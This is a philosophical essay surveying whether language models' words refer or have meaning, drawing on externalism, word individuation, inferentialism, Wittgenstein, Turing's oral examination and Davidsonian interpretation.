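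Putnam's most famous example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam holds that they were still referring to different liquids, because each community had always used the word for the liquid around it. A model trained on English and one trained on English\* are in the same position. If a model can inherit reference at all, an externalist would conclude that each model's "bat" refers to whatever its own community calls "bat".

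### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words may refer. Their example is Luke, a logic student whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from a one-sentence article. Luke reads there that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, but Luke believes the article and texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

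Luke's message is false, and it is about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. Luke may have beliefs that seem safer, such as that people in Peano's time called him "Peano", but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this too could be false. Even if everyone who knew Peano and Gödel called both of them "Georg Kreisel", and later writers gave them the names we use, Luke would still be referring to Peano.

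Suppose developers train a language model on the same article and it produces the same sentence. A common objection, close to the octopus argument, is that the model has received only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people have a history of using these strings to refer to things, and that this history can fix what the strings refer to even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to it either, and is even mistaken about it, since he thinks the name leads back to the man who proved the theorem.

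This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that training on text alone rules out reference. It doesn't establish that a model's words refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim that it does. They leave open whether the model's "Peano" is connected to Peano by the right kind of chain. They think chatbots look more like Luke than like ants in the sand, because chatbots take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways. This participation is weak evidence, since chatbots would look the same if readers were only pretending that the outputs had meaning.

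They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages on it. Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano, although he has never seen or touched anything outside. So lack of direct contact doesn't seem to prevent reference. But one of Izzy's messages is "Get me out of here!", and we naturally assume that he wants to get out, so the example doesn't show whether the history of his words would be enough for reference if he wanted and intended nothing.

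### Does keeping a reference require an intention?

Kripke himself didn't think a name's history was enough to settle what a speaker refers to. He also required the speaker to intend to keep the name's reference. Suppose someone hears the name "Napoleon" from people talking about the emperor and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he calls Napoleon in for dinner, he is referring to the aardvark.

Mandelkern and Linzen ask how much of an intention this requires. It may require only an implicit sense of oneself as one speaker among others and an implicit intention to use words as they do. An intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs can't be what is required, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Nor can an explicit thought about one's speech community, because many people refer to things without ever having one. Small children meet the slighter requirement, but ants don't. Mandelkern and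 Linzen leave open whether language models could. Someone might argue that they can't, because intending anything takes consciousness, or goals of one's own, and models have neither. Mandelkern and Linzen warn only against requiring more of a model than we require of a child.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist point about Luke, whom they turn into a student called Lucy. But they reject the principle that acquiring a word from a community is enough for using it with that community's meaning. They attribute this principle to Mandelkern and Linzen, who are in fact more cautious. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, deferring is something a speaker has to do, although she needn't do it consciously. When Lucy reads about Peano, she forms a new concept, which she can combine with others to think about him. She defers to the article because she got the concept from it, and because thoughts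 containing the concept lead her to say "Peano". If she later gave an aardvark the same name, she would form a second concept, which would explain what she said about the animal.

Both sides agree that Lucy is thinking of Peano because of her concept's history, since nothing else about the concept picks him out over Gödel. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't dismiss a model's "Peano" merely because the network's internal states, considered alone, have no connection to the man. They have to show that no state of the network plays the role that Lucy's concept plays in her. Their reasons for thinking so are open to dispute, and concern how models split up text and what developers train them to do.

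Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument against philosophers who don't require the intention at all. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask what this implies for "Muhammad", a name millions of people share. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, then when a chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, it is talking about the boxer. One could answer that we should look for the source of each use in its context, rather than a single source for every occurrence of the name. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that causes are everywhere, and most effects don't represent their causes. Sunburn, for example, is caused by the sun but doesn't refer to it. A theory of this kind has to explain which causal chains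 carry a reference.

### Which word did the speaker produce?

One answer is that in the right chains, each speaker repeats a word that someone else has used. To trace such a chain, we need to know which word a speaker has produced, and the sound isn't a reliable guide. "Capital" and "Capitol" can sound alike, and a mispronounced or misspelt word is usually still the same word.

In "Words" (1990), which Stone and Stojnić discuss, David Kaplan argues that a speaker's intention determines which word they say. A person who sincerely intends to repeat an examiner's word says that word, even if they pronounce it very badly. This explains how people with different accents can share a vocabulary. It also fits Kripke's chain, in which each person intends to keep using a name as others have.

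Slips of the tongue are a problem for Kaplan. Suppose a tennis player wants his racket and asks for his "tennis bat". He intended to say "racket", so if intention is enough, he said "racket" with a very strange pronunciation. But clearly he said "bat". Stone and Stojnić compare this to reaching for a racket and picking up a bat by mistake. If someone insists that a fleeting intention to say "bat" must have guided the player's mouth, then "intention" is just another name for whatever process picked the word.

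This selection of an entry from the speaker's stored vocabulary is what matters on the account that Stone and Stojnić adopt from Stojnić's earlier work. Psychologists distinguish selection from a later stage, in which the speaker arranges the sounds. Someone who says "fig beet" when she means "big feet" has selected the right words but put their sounds in the wrong order. Together, the two kinds of slip provide a way to compare the candidate rules.

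| Speaker wants to say | What comes out | Words produced, going by sound | Going by intention | Going by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tennis racket" | "tennis bat" | "tennis bat" | "tennis racket" | "tennis bat" |
| "big feet" | "fig beet" | "fig beet" | "big feet" | "big feet" |

If we go by sound, the second speaker has mentioned a fruit and a vegetable, which seems wrong. Only selection gives a plausible answer in both rows.

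Stone and Stojnić hold that the history of the entries in people's heads also matters, and that two people have used the same word if the entries they selected go back to the same coining. "Racket" for the sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and "racket" for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. Someone who knows only the sports word and hears "Cut the racket!" has to work out whether the speaker wants her to take a racket apart or is using a word she doesn't know. If she decides it is a new word, she adds an entry for it and joins the chain of people who pass the word on, which takes more than copying its sound.

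For Stone and Stojnić, the aardvark's owner has coined a second name that is spelt like the emperor's, rather than using the emperor's name with a new meaning. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. If the pet's name is a separate word, the case no longer shows that words keep their meaning only when speakers intend them to.

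Stone and Stojnić say that the circumstances of a naming determine what the new name refers to. Suppose a friend draws a rooster and a frog and says "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker," but meant to name them the other way round. Ted is still the rooster. That seems right about which animal gets which name, but the friend was at least trying to name something. So was the aardvark's owner, and it is hard to say what makes his "Napoleon" a new name rather than a repetition of an old one without mentioning that intention.

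Language models also make up names, and a new name has no chain of earlier uses behind it. When Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him, it wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose career in the French Revolution matched Robespierre's. They concluded that the name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and that it could do so only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić reply with the case of a human friend who writes much the same text while trying to describe Paul Barras, another figure of the period, because he misremembers the facts. On their view, the friend has written about Robespierre, though he meant to write about Barras. Kripke could partly agree, since he allowed that a name may first be given by description.

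### Names with producers and consumers

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) also argues that a model doesn't need communicative intentions to use words meaningfully. He takes up Emma Borg's suggestion that people may need intentions to set up the conventions of a language, but not each time they follow one. He then applies two existing theories of language to models.

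One is Gareth Evans's account of names. It has four parts.

1. Each name belongs to a practice, which includes a body of information that the community associates with the bearer. Some of it may be false.
2. Some people, the producers, can recognise the bearer and deal with it directly, and they add to the information.
3. Others, the consumers, never meet the bearer, and use the name by drawing on information that is already in circulation.
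4. Consumers depend on there having been producers, but they use the name in the full sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

Grindrod argues that language models are consumers. In training they take in information associated with names, which they show by answering questions about the bearers and then rephrasing or expanding on the answers. Even early models could often be prompted to classify the names in a sentence such as "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as belonging to a person, a place and an organisation. But models are only ever consumers, he says, so they depend on people to keep names connected to the world. This middle position is attractive because it concedes something to the sceptic. The claim that models are only consumers fits systems that learn from text alone, but a system that could recognise people through a camera might have some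 claim to be a producer.

However, Evans himself required speakers to show an intention to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement. He thinks Evans wanted it mainly for names with several bearers, and that something else, such as the way the conversation continues, could serve that purpose. He may be right, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye dispute whether the intention can be dropped. The support here comes from Grindrod's revision of Evans's theory, not from the original.

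### Words with a function

The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, gives speakers' mental states an even smaller role. She starts from the fact that people keep reproducing a word partly because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. This useful effect is the word's function. The function of statements, for example, is to produce beliefs. A statement that nobody believes still has this function, because the function comes from the past uses it descends from.

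Millikan holds that a thing has meaning only if it has a function and needs to correspond to facts to perform it. A heart has a function but means nothing, because it doesn't meet the second condition. A bee's dance gets other bees to respond usefully because features of the dance correspond to facts about nectar. A statement likewise produces a useful belief by corresponding to how things are, which is why it can be true or false.

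On Grindrod's reading of Millikan, an occurrence of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why it occurs there. The ant's track is not meaningful, because it resembles a sentence only by coincidence. Grindrod argues that a language model's words are meaningful because the model learns from a huge record of people using words for various purposes. To predict where "bat" will occur next, it has to learn the factors that lead people to use the word, and those factors then help to determine when the model produces it.

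Grindrod contrasts this with a much simpler program that picks each word based only on the one before it. He thinks such a program captures too little about words for their functions to explain its output. But its table of word pairs also comes from people who used the words for a purpose, so the difference looks like one of degree. He doesn't say how much of a word's function has to be part of the explanation.

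### Three claims that can't all be true

Stone and Stojnić present the whole dispute as a choice between three claims.

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. It can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots don't have communicative intentions.

It cannot all be true that chatbots produce meaningful text, that they lack intentions, and that meaning depends on intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Cappelen and Dever, in more recent work, reject the second and describe ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić reject the third.

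They doubt that chatbots have the intentions because the system that scores a chatbot's answers during training rates pieces of text, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently favour texts that convey one particular message. Suppose a chatbot has learned to favour the word "yes". If a user guesses that P is the right answer when it is really Q, the chatbot might reply "Yes, it's Q." It says "yes" because the word scores well, not because it wants to tell the user that he was right.

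Stone and Stojnić replace intentions with three requirements. The text must consist of conventional forms, the process that produced it must have selected words with the right history, and the words must fit into an organised conversation, with answers to questions and corrections of earlier claims. They compare chatbots to chess programs, whose moves can be legal, or brilliant, even though the programs aren't intentionally following the rules. The comparison illustrates how something can conform to a convention without taking part in it as people do. It is imperfect because programmers built the chess program to play chess, whereas no designer decided what a given chatbot reply should convey.

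The producer of a meaningful sentence might therefore mean nothing by it. Stone and Stojnić imagine three bots that hold the same conversation with a user. The first passes on messages that human crowd workers wrote. The second finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and joins them together with simple paraphrases. The third is a language model. If meaning required communicative intentions, the same sentence would mean something when it came from the first bot and have at most a borrowed meaning when it came from the second, and it would be unclear whether it meant anything when it came from the third. Stone and Stojnić think that the sentence means the same in all three cases. Readers can check it against the facts in the same way, and developers who want to fix a false sentence start from what it means.

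This argument is persuasive about what readers and developers need, but less so about what meaning is, because someone who believes in ersatz meaning would also expect readers to treat the three bots alike. The slips of the tongue are stronger evidence, because they show that people can say things they didn't intend to say, though in every case the speaker intended to say something.

### Do other words work like names?

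Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the externalist argument covers only a small part of the vocabulary. They grant, at least to begin with, that it works for names such as "Peano" and for natural kind terms such as "water". But they say that words such as "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" lead back to concepts in people's minds, with no object at the end of the chain. Words such as "here", "now" and "us" raise a different problem, because they depend on a speaker who is somewhere and has someone in mind. If a chatbot writes "It is raining here," it's unclear where it is supposed to be raining.

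The objection is fair against anyone who generalises from "Peano" to the whole of English. It is weaker against views on which a word's history needn't lead back to an object. On Millikan's account, a word has a function if people keep reproducing it for what it does, and this can be as true of "democracy" as of "water". Stone and Stojnić require only that someone coined the word and a line of users followed, which is true of "if" too. They also argue that rules of language determine what pronouns refer to, so the words of a doctor with a stopped watch can pick out a time he didn't have in mind. "Here" is harder for them, because a chatbot's "here" may well not refer to any place. "It is raining here" would then be neither true nor false, though "raining" would still have its usual meaning.

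Baggio and Murphy also have deeper doubts about externalism. They hold that people, rather than words, refer to things, and that a word is more like an instruction to the hearer's mind. They imagine a model trained only on pictures of ant tracks that happen to spell English sentences, and ask whether its fluent output would have any philosophical significance. They consider the answer obvious, and presumably it is "no". Externalists can agree, because the tracks have no history of use and so, on the externalist view, the model's words refer to nothing, although the text might be indistinguishable from a normal chatbot's.

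Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to judge what models write, for example by saying which parts of a model's biography of Peano are false. So they suggest that a model's text can be *about* Peano or electrons without referring to them, because it is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. This compromise is sensible, but it seems to rely on the history it was meant to avoid. The same text would be about something else if the imagined person spoke English\*, and we imagine an English speaker because the model learned from English speakers.

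### The parrot's history

A parrot that squawks "Boston" learned the sound from its owner, who learned the name from other people, and so on back to whoever first gave the city its name. If this history alone were enough to make a word refer, the parrot would be referring to Boston.

On some versions of the view, anyone who acquires a word from a community uses it with that community's meaning, so a parrot's squawk of "Boston" refers to the city. A defender could reply that the parrot isn't using the word, but the theory was meant to explain what counts as using a word. Cappelen and Dever's earlier proposal can exclude the parrot only by denying that the sounds it heard gave it information about Boston. They would then need to explain how a language model's training text differs in this respect.

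Kripke can easily exclude the parrot, because it doesn't intend to use the name as its owner does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the parrot has no concept of Boston leading it to make the sound. But a language model may fail these tests too, in which case they don't help someone who wants to say that the model means its words and the parrot doesn't.

Stone and Stojnić can say that the parrot has stored a sound and not a word, since its "Boston" has no links to a meaning or a grammatical role. Their stitching bot makes this answer harder to defend, because if the passages it copies keep their histories, it isn't obvious why a sound the parrot copies doesn't. The best remaining difference is that the bot's sentences fit the conversation, whereas the parrot will say "Boston" in answer to anything.

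On Millikan's account, the function of "Boston" explains why the owner kept saying the word, and so why the bird heard it. It doesn't explain why the bird repeats it, if the bird would have copied a squeaky hinge just as readily. A harder case is a parrot that keeps saying "hello" partly because visitors then come over and talk to it, which is something like what the word does for people. Someone who follows Millikan might have to accept that this parrot is greeting its visitors, in a small way.

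Evans's account excludes the parrot because consumers of a name have to take in some of the information that goes with it. Even Luke, who was wrong about what Peano had done, could have told his friend that Peano was a person and had proved something. The parrot has only the sound, so it can't add that Boston is a city or object when someone says that Boston is something else.

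## The view that meaning a word is knowing how to reason with it

It is easy to deny that a parrot means "Boston" if it says the word in answer to anything. The case is harder if a trainer has taught the parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and at no other time. This parrot is as reliable as a person with normal eyesight and, unlike the octopus, has plenty of contact with red things. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that the American philosopher Robert Brandom has several times introduced his view of language by asking how such a parrot differs from a human observer who makes the same noise in the same circumstances.

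Brandom's answer, taken from Wilfrid Sellars, is that the observer can reason with the sentence. She knows what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. Philosophers call these relations the sentence's inferential role. Inferentialists think that meaning consists in inferential role.

### What the observer adds

Like the parrot, a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees sorts its surroundings into two kinds. Brandom points out in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* that a lump of iron does too, since it rusts in some places and not in others. He accepts that the human observer differs from all of these because she understands her words, but he finds this uninformative because understanding is what we were trying to explain.

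Suppose the trainer shows a tomato to the parrot and to a girl, and each says "That's red." The girl will also agree that the tomato is coloured. If someone calls it green, she will realise that one of them must be wrong. If a friend in the next room tells her he has something scarlet, she can conclude that it is red without seeing it. The parrot does none of this. On Brandom's view, the squawk therefore means nothing to the parrot, though it may mean something to us, because we can draw conclusions from it as we do from a reading on a dial.

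The girl has to be able to tell good inferences from bad ones in practice, but she doesn't have to state any rules. It is less clear how many inferences she must master, because Brandom requires mastery of "at least some" of a concept's connections to other concepts. A parrot that learned to add "That's coloured" after "That's red" would only have learned to make a longer sound. But if it also objected when someone called the red thing "green", went from "scarlet" to "red", and had hundreds of other such responses that it could combine in new situations, it would be hard to say what it still lacked.

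It follows that nobody can have just one concept. The girl can't understand "red" without understanding some other words, such as "coloured" or "green". A language also couldn't consist only of reports like "That's red", because a sentence that never serves as a reason for anything isn't a report.

The idea that content depends on inference goes back at least to Frege. In 1879 he held that "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" has the same conceptual content as "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea", because the same conclusions follow from both, whatever other premises one adds. Inferentialists start from which inferences are good and hope to explain reference later, whereas externalists start from what words refer to.

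Most of these inferences depend on the meanings of words like "west" and "lightning" rather than on formal logic. Sellars called them "material" inferences. Someone who knows that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can infer that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, and someone who sees lightning can infer that there will soon be thunder. A logician might reply that the speaker relies on an unstated premise, such as "If there is lightning, there will be thunder." Brandom asks what we gain by crediting people with this hidden logic when they need only show that they can tell good inferences from bad ones.

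In *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom distinguishes an observer's ability to draw inferences from the act of endorsing a claim. Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop, shows the difference. John can reliably tell green ties from blue ones until the shop gets electric lighting. He finds that ties he calls green indoors often turn out to be blue in daylight. He is still inclined to say "It's green", but he learns to hold back and say "It looks green". Both remarks come from the same inclination, but only "It's green" commits him to something that could turn out to be false. A parrot with the same inclination would go on saying "That's green."

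### When does a pupil start to understand?

If understanding is an ability, we can ask when a person acquires it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* contains a well-known argument against looking for the answer in an inner event. Someone writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and a man who is watching exclaims "Now I can go on!" He may have tried out formulas until he found that *aₙ* = *n*² + *n* − 1 fits, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or just continued it with no particular thought. None of these events is the understanding itself. The formula, for example, could occur to someone who didn't understand the series. Wittgenstein concludes that the circumstances in which the formula occurs to the man justify his exclamation. These presumably include his having learned some algebra.

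Wittgenstein then turns to reading, by which he means only turning print into speech, or something similar such as playing from a score. Vinten (2013), in *§156*, cites Peter Hacker's explanation for this odd restriction: Wittgenstein wants to use reading to clarify understanding, so he can't assume we already know what it is to understand a text.

A practised reader can read a newspaper aloud correctly while thinking about something else, and be unable to say afterwards what he read. A beginner spells out some words with great effort, guesses others and knows parts of the passage by heart. When he recites a part he knows, his teacher says that he isn't really reading. Wittgenstein points out that, for any single word, the same thing may go through the mind of a pupil who is reciting and of someone who is reading. This counts against the view, suggested by the teacher's remark, that reading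 is a special conscious activity and that only the pupil can know whether he is doing it. If concentration were the mark of reading, the beginner would often meet that standard better than the practised reader.

A teacher who wanted to know whether a pupil could read would give him a page he had never seen. Whether he can read depends on what he can do with other words and other pages, so an experience he has while saying one word couldn't show that he can read, even to him.

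This also means that there may be no first moment of understanding. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write out the numbers. At first he puts them in a random order. Then he makes a more regular mistake, writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, though there is no sharp line between a random mistake and a systematic one. Eventually he usually continues the series correctly. Wittgenstein says we can't state how far the pupil has to get before we can say that he has mastered it. One success in a hundred attempts is too few, but no particular success marks the start of mastery.

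A child plausibly comes to mean "red" gradually. She clearly doesn't mean the word when she first babbles it and clearly does a few years later, but there may be no particular day on which she began to. So someone who claims that an animal or a machine partly understands a word doesn't have to be able to say when the understanding started.

### Turing's oral examination

If no inner experience is decisive, we can still question the speaker. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, "and not by the chance fall of symbols". Turing (1950) replies that we could question the machine, as examiners already question people in an oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether they really understand a subject or have "learnt it parrot fashion".

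He imagines an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick reminds it, in a way, of Christmas. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and says Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that the examiner can't be serious, since by "a winter's day" one means a typical winter's day and not a special one like Christmas.

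The last answer is the most impressive. The examiner argues from plausible premises, and the machine rejects the conclusion by explaining how people use the phrase. A machine that only played a recording of a sonnet couldn't do this. Turing thinks Jefferson had such a device in mind when he said that a machine might signal its feelings by "an easy contrivance", and doubts that Jefferson would have said the same of a machine that answered like this.

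The examination works only if the examiner asks something for which the candidate has no stored answer. A language model would prove nothing by reproducing Turing's own dialogue, which has been in print for decades. It would give much better evidence that it meant its words if it could defend its choice of words in an unfamiliar poem against objections nobody had raised before.

Turing treats passing the examination as evidence of understanding, but he doesn't define understanding as the ability to pass. An inferentialist can say that understanding is the ability to support a claim and respond to objections, which the examination tests directly. Searle would disagree, because he thinks the man in the Chinese room could pass an examination in Chinese without understanding the language.

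### What text can supply

Unlike the parrot, which can pick out red things but can't reason about them, a language model that has learned only from text can perhaps reason about red things even though it can't pick them out. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that such models have probably acquired important parts of meaning, because meaning depends largely on how concepts relate to one another.

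They first attack the octopus argument's assumption that reference determines meaning. People can think about aphid-sized accordions, which don't exist, and perpetual motion machines, which are impossible. People can also reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio. Even "postage stamp", which refers to familiar objects, is hard to explain by pointing at them. Stamps could be made of clear glass, or be too small to see, or be larger than a house for posting very large packages. Intelligent ants might use scents as stamps. Nobody has considered all these things in advance, yet we recognise them as stamps because, roughly, someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to have the letters delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them.

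This is a good argument against explaining the meaning of "stamp" by a list of examples or physical features. It is weaker against externalists, who don't think a speaker has to know what her words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill still allow for reference, but they treat it as one optional part of a concept's role, a part that matters more for "water" than for "justice".

They argue that a model has acquired part of the role of "postage stamp" once it assigns a high probability to the claim that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered. A model can learn such connections from text because people's concepts helped to produce the text. Similarly, one can develop a theory of gravity by measuring the moon's movements, because gravity produces them.

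Colour is a good test, since a model trained on text has never seen any. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which a text-trained model recovered much of the structure of colour space, meaning how similar colours are to one another. In another study from that year, Patel and Pavlick found that models needed only a few examples linking words to real cases to link the rest of their vocabulary too. These results concern early models and show something about structure, not that the models understood "red". But they suggest that text contains much of what the parrot lacks.

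Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we can't tell what a model means from its architecture, its training data or the task it was trained on, and that we have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. This is a useful answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who infer that because a model is trained on prediction, any beliefs it has must be about which pieces of text follow which.

The role that Piantadosi and Hill describe consists of relations among states inside a system, whereas Brandom's consists of inferences that count as correct in a practice where speakers hold one another to what they say. A network could have all the right internal relations and still not be part of such a practice.

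Many critics also suspect that the transitions inside a language model are not inferences at all, only associations that mimic inference. Sellars considered and rejected the same suggestion about people's material inferences, that they are associations "concealing their intellectual nudity with stolen 'therefores'". One could check by asking a model about places it hasn't read about, such as two invented villages, where a grasp of "west" will help but an association between the names "Pittsburgh" and "Princeton" won't. Experiments on whether models can apply the concepts they define address a similar question.

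### The electrical panel

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that structure can't determine content, even for a word that seems to be all structure. "And" doesn't refer to any object, and many philosophers think two rules fix its meaning:

1. From A and B, one may infer "A and B".
2. From "A and B", one may infer A, and one may infer B.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even if a model always conforms to these rules, its "and" could still be meaningless. It follows the same pattern as an AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Here 1 and 0 could stand for true and false, but they could equally stand for high and low voltage, or bright and dim lights on an electrical panel.

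The pattern doesn't even determine which logical word is involved. If we reverse the usual reading, so that 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false", the same component computes "or" instead of "and".

| Inputs | Output | With 1 as true and 0 as false | With 0 as true and 1 as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false and false: false | true or true: true |
| 0, 1 | 0 | false and true: false | true or false: true |
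| 1, 0 | 0 | true and false: false | false or true: true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true and true: true | false or false: false |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already have content, and they deny that those sentences do. They add that describing the rules as relating sentences rather than truths wouldn't help, because something would still have to make the model's vectors stand for sentences.

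The AND-gate is too simple to count against inferentialism. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a symbol means "and" only if it interacts in the right way with symbols for "true" and "false" in a larger system. An electrical panel has nothing that behaves like "not", let alone like "west" or "scarlet". Inferences also have a direction that the table lacks. One may infer A from "A and B" but not from "A or B", so if a system really used these sentences as reasons, we could tell which word it was using. The claim that the surrounding sentences have no content comes from the earlier argument about intentions, so anyone who rejected that argument has no new reason to accept the claim.

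But adding more words doesn't completely solve the problem, which also arises for the whole vocabulary of English\*, the imaginary language with the same patterns as English but wildly different meanings. If a word's role consists only of its relations to other words, "bat" has the same role in both languages, so it should mean the same thing in both. Inferentialists can reply that people who speak English\* don't say "bat" when they see a bat. This is a good reply, but it relies on what speakers perceive and do, not just on relations among words.

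### Links to the world at both ends

Human speech is connected to the world through perception and action. A girl sees a tomato and says that it is red, and a man who hears that the river is rising carries his furniture upstairs. A model that only receives and produces text has neither connection to the world.

Inferentialists can't dismiss this objection, because Sellars and Brandom partly agree with it. Brandom adapts a remark of Kant's to say that responses to the world would be blind without inferences, and inferences would be empty without responses to the world. So if the parrot's squawk is blind, the sentences of a model trained only on text may be empty, and Sellars doesn't count empty moves as moves in a language.

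An experiment by Durt and colleagues illustrates what emptiness might be. They asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, a survey question about strange experiences during the Covid pandemic. It replied that it had been feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus. A reader can draw all the usual conclusions from this reply, such as that the speaker was worried about falling ill. But no anxiety led to the answer, and no action would follow from it, such as avoiding a crowded train. Durt and colleagues suggest that such texts are convincing partly because readers supply the missing context.

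Piantadosi and Hill accept that perception and action like ours might give machines the richest understanding, but they think this would add to a meaning that is already there. When chemists discovered that water is H₂O, they enriched a concept that already had meaning. The comparison supports the idea that meaning comes in degrees, but it doesn't show that a concept can have meaning without any link to the world, because people had been drinking and washing in water long before chemistry.

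A better reply is that not every word needs its own link. A person blind from birth can mean "red" and reason well about it, although she has never recognised a red thing by sight. Brandom also allows for theoretical concepts, which people apply only by inference, but he requires that some of a speaker's concepts have a use in reports. A system that could read a river gauge and close a lock gate would have links to the world through both observation and action. If its use of "rising" depended on the gauge, its sentences about the river would no longer be empty in the way that GPT-3's report of anxiety was. It would be much less clear whether its sentences about love or hunger were still empty in that way.

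### Who answers for the inference?

Even a system with eyes and hands might draw inferences without being responsible for them. When the girl says that the tomato is red, others can ask her how she knows, and can hold her to what follows, such as that the tomato is coloured. Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to claim. A program may derive theorems without making mistakes, but nobody thinks it has committed itself to their truth.

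Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this idea to language models. He combines it with Wittgenstein's notion of a language game, an activity such as giving orders or telling jokes, in which words have a role and people can use them correctly or incorrectly. In Fenoglio's view, a person and a model take part in a language game, but only the person judges what is said and answers for it. He gives three conditions.

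1. Only the person applies standards of correctness.
2. Only people are accountable for what they do with the model's output.
3. The output has standing in the conversation only if people take it up, even if just to reject it.

Fenoglio says that these conditions hold however capable the model is, though a better model makes them easier to forget. He thinks a chatbot that invents a fact has produced a fluent sentence that fails to meet the reader's standards, but hasn't broken a commitment, because it never made one.

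Other recent work inspired by Wittgenstein is also cautious about treating models as speakers. On Fenoglio's account, O'Connor argues that behaviour alone can't settle whether models are our fellow players in language games, and Bottazzi and colleagues argue that models' fluency bewitches us. They think a conversation needs participants who can keep track of what they are talking about through contradictions and changes of context. They find models incapable of this and conclude that the communication is an illusion. Fenoglio accepts their diagnosis but thinks communication still takes place, because it is complete once a receiver has interpreted what was produced. Durt and colleagues likewise warn against reading Wittgenstein's "use" as statistical patterns in text, since he meant the use of words within a shared human life.

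One answer to Fenoglio is that models do some scorekeeping themselves. A chatbot can withdraw a claim when a user shows that it is false, give reasons for another, and point out that the user said the opposite earlier. If scorekeeping is a practical skill, as Brandom's talk of know-how suggests, this looks like at least a limited form of it. Fenoglio replies that no behaviour could be enough, because what matters is a speaker's position. The speaker must belong to a practice in which others can challenge and sanction her and she bears the consequences.

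This protects his view from any experimental result but makes it less convincing as an account of meaning. A court that refuses to hear a slave's testimony denies her standing as a witness, but it doesn't change what her words mean. Fenoglio could reply that she has standing among other people, which is true, but her words also seem to mean something in the courtroom. His third condition has a similar limitation. If the lock-keeper writes a note about the river and the wind blows it away before anyone reads it, the note has played no part in any conversation, but it still means that the river is rising.

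His view is more plausible as an account of who is responsible for what a model produces. But the way children learn to speak still complicates the claim that ability and standing are separate. Parents correct a toddler who calls a lime red, and ask her whether she is sure, well before she can answer for what she says. They treat her as a speaker, and she gradually becomes one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such standing, but he denies that it could earn it just by becoming more capable.

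## The view that a speaker means what it is best interpreted as meaning

When a toddler points at a lime and says "red", she may know what "red" means and have mistaken the colour, or she may see the colour correctly and think that "red" is the word for it. Her parents can't tell which from the remark alone, because it depends on both what she believes and what she means by the word. They find out from what else she says and does, such as which crayon she hands over when they ask for the red one.

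Donald Davidson thought that we understand every speaker in this way. Imagine an interpreter among people whose language nobody has ever translated. She can observe which sentences they accept and in what circumstances. If she knew either what they believed or what their sentences meant, she could work out the other. She knows neither, so she has to assign both together, looking for the combination that makes most sense of everything they say and do. To start, she must assume that they are right about most of what is in front of them. As Cappelen and Dever note in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Davidson thought that error is possible only against a background of widespread success, so that nobody could have one belief without having many others.

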